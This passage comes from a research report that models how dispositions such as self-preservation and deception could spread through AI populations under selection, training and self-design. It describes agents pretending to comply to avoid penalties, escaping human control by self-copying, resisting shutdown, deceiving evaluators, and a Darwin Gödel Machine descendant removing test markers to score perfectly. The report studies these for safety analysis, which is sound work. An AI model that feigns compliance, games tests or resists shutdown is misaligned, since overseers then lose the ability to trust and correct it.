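This is the time formula with the average log growth, Δ, in place of ln(1 + s). It gives a minimum because the log ratio grows by Δ per period on average and must grow by at least ln(1/z), which it may overshoot on the last step. With one purge every 30 periods, Δ is 0.0154, and carriers that start at one in a million need at least 898 periods on average to become as common as non-carriers. Without purges, they would need 145.

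The actual time could differ greatly from the average. Lo and Zhao show that random fluctuations in the log ratio grow with the square root of the number of generations. In the example with a purge every 30 periods, the standard deviation after 898 periods is about 13, nearly as large as the 13.8 the log ratio has to gain. An early cluster of purges could also end the spread. If the disposition starts with 1,000 carriers in a billion agents, there is about a one in three chance that purges will at some point cut the carriers to one or none.

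Lo and Zhao also simulated how long a mixed AI population takes to settle after humans stop controlling which systems replicate. They started with equal numbers of 101 types, with aligned shares from 0 to 100% in one-point steps. For 40 AI generations, a penalty cut the replication of self-directed instances by 30%, and humans gave instances they judged aligned a reward worth 10% of normal growth. Once both ended, only human help after shared failures favoured alignment, and AI could not restore itself. A self-directed instance left 1.5 successors in a normal generation, and each instance that humans restored after a failure left one.

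The simulations covered three combinations of failure probability, cost of helping and targeting accuracy, with 500 random sequences of failures. Selection eventually brought the aligned share to 48%, 20% and 38%. But over the first 50 AI generations after control ended, the average aligned share was at least 87% in all three cases. The median time to come within five percentage points of the final value ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is roughly 300 to 1,300 years.

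The population approaches the best type slowly because similar types grow almost as fast. In the simplest version of the model, for example, if failures occur in 5% of generations and helping reduces reproduction by 10%, the best aligned share is 50%. A fully aligned lineage falls behind the best type by about 1.7% per generation, but a lineage that is 60% aligned falls behind by only 0.09%. The best type would need about 740 generations to double its numbers relative to the 60% lineage.

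These simulations measure how an already varied population settles, so 600 to 2,200 generations is not an estimate of how long a rare disposition takes to spread. They also show that a population's behaviour soon after controls end can be a poor predictor of what selection eventually favours. In the case that settled at 20%, the population was still mostly aligned during the first 50 generations.

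## What changes when agents learn or design their successors?

Selection among agents with fixed behaviour can take hundreds of generations to do what inherited learning does in about 20. So far in this report, a disposition has spread only because its carriers outlasted other agents or left more copies. But developers also train agents, and some agents now write the code of their own successors. Either process can change every agent in a population at once, so a disposition may spread even if no agent had it at the start.

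### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, every agent chooses one of two actions in each generation, and the environment then rewards the same action for everybody. Agents that chose it each leave the same number of copies, and the rest leave none. Selection this harsh is plausible. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization* that a training loop can run many copies of a model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the others.

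Let f be the fraction of a type's agents that choose the first action, and p the probability that the environment rewards it. If p is 0.8, a type whose agents all choose the first action does well until the environment rewards the second action, then dies out. A type's long-run success again depends on the average logarithm of its growth, which is highest when f equals p.

Now let p change from p_old to p_new. Most agents still behave in the way that suited the old environment, but a share q0 happens to match the new one. These adapted agents have a growth advantage, in average log growth per generation, of

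Δ = p_new × ln(p_new/p_old) + (1 − p_new) × ln[(1 − p_new)/(1 − p_old)]

If p moves from 0.5 to 0.6, Δ is about 0.020.

The first mechanism, Darwinian evolution, is selection among fixed types. When adapted agents are rare, the expected wait grows in proportion to

ln(1/q0) / Δ

Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. In this example, the adapted type takes about 690 generations to grow from one in a million agents to half the population, and roughly another 110 to reach 90%. By then, the population has eliminated 99% of the growth loss caused by its outdated behaviour. The loss is nearly proportional to the square of the distance from the best behaviour, so closing 90% of the distance removes 99% of the loss. If no agent is adapted at the start, the adapted type never appears, because the model has no mutation.

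Under the second mechanism, Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned. In each generation the badly adapted type closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap:

f′ = f + λ(p_new − f)

With λ = 10%, f rises from 0.5 to 0.51, then to 0.519, and so on towards 0.6. The growth loss shrinks roughly as (1 − λ)^(2t) and has fallen by 99% after 22 generations. Starting with one adapted agent in a million instead of none makes almost no difference.

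The original adapted agents barely spread in this case. Their advantage disappears as the others learn, and in a typical run it raises their odds by only about 11% in total. Their lineage still makes up only about 1.1 in a million agents, even though the whole population has come to behave as they do.

In the long run, learning is faster than selection only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 2% in this example. Lo and Zhao also simulated a larger change, from 0.4 to 0.6, with adapted agents starting at 1 in 10,000. Selection alone removed 99% of the loss in 145 generations. Adding learning cut this to 22 generations when λ was 10%, but raised it to 223 when λ was 1%. Slow learning erodes the adapted type's advantage before that type can take over.

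In the third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, agents also search. Each generation creates n variants of its behaviour, an evaluator keeps the best one, and learning then improves it further. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from zero to a maximum, ρ. The gap is therefore multiplied in each generation by

(1 − λ)(1 − ρU)

where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

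Generations needed to remove part of the growth loss after a change from 0.4 to 0.6 (simulations by Lo and Zhao, with λ = 10% and ρ = 50%):

| Loss removed | Selection alone | With learning | With learning and 1 variant | With learning and 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The first variant helps far more than the next nine. With these settings, a generation can close at most 55% of the gap, so removing 99% of the loss would take at least three generations even with unlimited search. If each variant takes 5% as much effort as a generation of learning, using five variants minimizes the total effort. The model's assumptions favor search, though, because every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is uncertain.

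### Spread without a founder

The model concerns any two competing actions, so applying these results to self-preservation is an inference. Suppose one action helps keep an agent in use, such as making itself hard to replace, and all agents take it 0.1% of the time. If training closes 10% of the remaining gap between that rate and 50% in each generation, the rate is 5% after one generation, 26% after seven and 45% after 22. This increase doesn't require a rare founder or depend on some agents leaving more copies than others.

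A developer is unlikely to set such a target on purpose, but might come close to it by training new agents on the records of the agents that customers kept longest, if some of those had lasted because they were hard to remove.

Training can also reduce the tendency. If each generation of training removes 10% of what remains, a rate of 50% falls to 0.05% in 66 generations. A 1% selection advantage would be too small to offset that decline.

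Both directions require successors to inherit what agents learn. In the model, λ combines how much agents change in a generation with how faithfully they pass the change on, so it is zero if they pass on nothing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between three kinds of self-improvement. Local improvement lasts only for one episode. Persistent adaptation carries over into later interactions. Recursive development changes the procedures that produce and approve future updates, so it could change λ, which Lo and Zhao hold constant.

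*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts changes to an agent's code, tools or prompts as recursive self-design, even if the model's weights stay the same. To qualify, feedback must influence which descendants are kept, and those descendants must be able to become parents in later rounds. Its closest example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code.

How long would training against self-preservation last? Brennan and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an agent learns a rule of conduct from people and then enters a sandbox where an automated scorer rewards only finished tasks. Accepting shutdown in the middle of a task is a rule that such a scorer would punish. Their simplest learner counts how often each action has been rewarded. After H lessons in following the rule and n in breaking it, the fraction of copies that break it is

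(1 + n) / (2 + H + n)

After 1,000 lessons in accepting shutdown, it would therefore take 1,000 contrary lessons before half the copies kept working instead of shutting down. An evaluator would probably see a violation much sooner. If the evaluator checked one randomly chosen copy each time the situation arose in the sandbox, the chance of having seen a violation would exceed 50% by the 37th check, when fewer than 4% of copies broke the rule. If the evaluator checked 100 copies each time, a violation would probably show up by the fourth round of checks.

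That protection depends on memory. A learner that moves 10% of the way towards each new lesson gradually forgets old ones, so seven contrary lessons are enough to reverse its behaviour, however many it had before. Training would quickly remove a self-preserving habit from such a learner, but the habit could return just as quickly. Brennan and colleagues also found that memory mattered in small neural networks, but their experiments do not establish which kind of learner a deployed language model more closely resembles.

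### Training and selection on a faulty measure

Training against self-preservation is limited by how well the developer can measure it. Lo and Zhao examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is f = 0.6 but the evaluator steers agents towards 0.58. Agents approach 0.58 quickly, and more search gets them there sooner but doesn't correct the error. Agents that already behave correctly, and that the training doesn't change, have an advantage of only about 0.0008 per generation. Starting at one in a million, they would need roughly 16,700 generations to reach half the population. Selection takes even longer to correct a smaller evaluator error.

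That kind of correction could be unwelcome when the disposition is self-preservation. A developer might train agents to accept shutdown while operators' everyday decisions slightly favoured those that resist. In the model, a resistant lineage that missed this training would then grow relative to the others, although the effect might take thousands of generations to matter.

Agents can also improve their scores by tampering with the test. Lo and Zhao describe a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for invented tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

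Penalties have a similar weakness. In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator that cuts the number of copies of any agent it judges to be self-directed. Agents can respond in four ways: remain openly self-directed and risk the penalty, comply, pretend to comply, or escape by copying themselves outside human control. In one example, complying reduces an agent's growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. The evaluator misjudges 10% of the agents that comply or are openly self-directed, but never catches the pretenders.

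Compliance then grows fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an agent's copies. If the penalty is weaker, openly self-directed agents grow faster. If it is stronger, pretenders grow faster, because compliant agents that the evaluator misjudges lose too many copies. At a penalty of 90%, compliant agents keep 82% of their maximum growth and pretenders keep 85%. The time formula shows that pretenders would then need about 372 generations to go from one per million compliant agents to equal numbers.

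Better evaluation would help more than a harsher penalty. If the evaluator misjudged fewer than 5.6% of compliant agents, compliance would beat pretending at any penalty. The assumption that pretenders are never caught is pessimistic, but Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which models under strong pressure hid their misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In that experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning.

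### Harris's tree of self-designed programs

Harris models programs that can change much more from one generation to the next than Lo and Zhao's agents, which adjust a single behaviour step by step. All the programs that could ever arise form an endless branching tree, in which each program appears only once and has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. People control only each program's fitness, which is again the computing power its descendants get.

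Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls in every generation because people have no better program to choose.

A program's own fitness also says little about how its line will do later. To measure long-run success, Harris defines the lineage exponent as the limit, as t grows, of

Z(t)^(1/t)

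where Z(t) is the number of a program's descendants after t generations. It is the average factor by which the line grows per generation in the long run.

For example, program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. A's line is larger for the first eight generations. B's overtakes it in the ninth, and the gap keeps widening because B's line grows by 10% each generation while A's stays the same size. An operator who compared the two after five generations would wrongly choose A.

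The exponent gives a criterion for when a trait takes over. Divide all programs into those with the trait and those without it. If the first group has the higher long-run growth factor, its share approaches 100%. If a group's growth factor does not converge, the criterion compares the lowest long-run value for the first group with the highest for the second. The first group's growth includes programs that have the trait although their parents did not. The criterion does not show how long takeover will take. A group that grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation will eventually displace one that stays constant, but if it starts at one in a million, it needs about 13,800 generations to reach half the population.

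Harris adds a condition called η-locking so that fitness can reach its maximum. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and designs only copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average then approaches the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. Locked copies preserve each improvement, and selection gradually removes everything worse. Without them, a good design can disappear as soon as its successors replace it. If fitness has no upper limit, locking is not enough, and programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

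Harris also proves that, with bounded fitness, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. This bears on self-preservation because a program that proposes only itself as its successor makes its own copying more likely. Locked programs can spread without being fitter, because programs can become locked but never unlocked. If all programs are equally fit and 1% of the successors of unlocked programs are locked copies, a population with no locked programs at first is half locked after 69 generations. People could still prevent this spread by refusing computing power to programs that merely copy themselves.

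### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. A program's skill at one has no effect on its successors' skill at the other. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts reach their maximum. For example, if capability contributes up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3, the most capable honest program has a fitness of 1.5 and its deceptive counterpart has 1.8. With this 20% advantage, the deceptive type grows from one in a million to half the population in about 76 generations if each type produces only successors of its own type.

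The proof would still hold if the second part were another trait that adds to fitness in the same way as deception. For example, a tendency to make operators reluctant to withdraw computing power would also reach its maximum. The important assumption is that the trait adds to fitness, which deception would not do if evaluators usually caught it.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This could remove the reward for deceiving people, but Harris accepts that programs might still exploit the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant exploited its test when it removed the markers. Even with an objective test of useful work, an agent could still gain by making itself hard to replace if operators' reluctance to replace it affected how much computing power its descendants received.

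The model leaves out communication, alliances and strategic behaviour among AI systems. It also rules out merging code from different lineages. Developers do this often, and it would let a disposition pass from one lineage to another without either displacing the other. Each program's design probabilities are fixed, so a program cannot change its plans after seeing which successors people choose. A real agent that could see these choices might design successors to match. A trait that people rewarded by accident could then spread much faster than it would through selection of programs that happened to have it.
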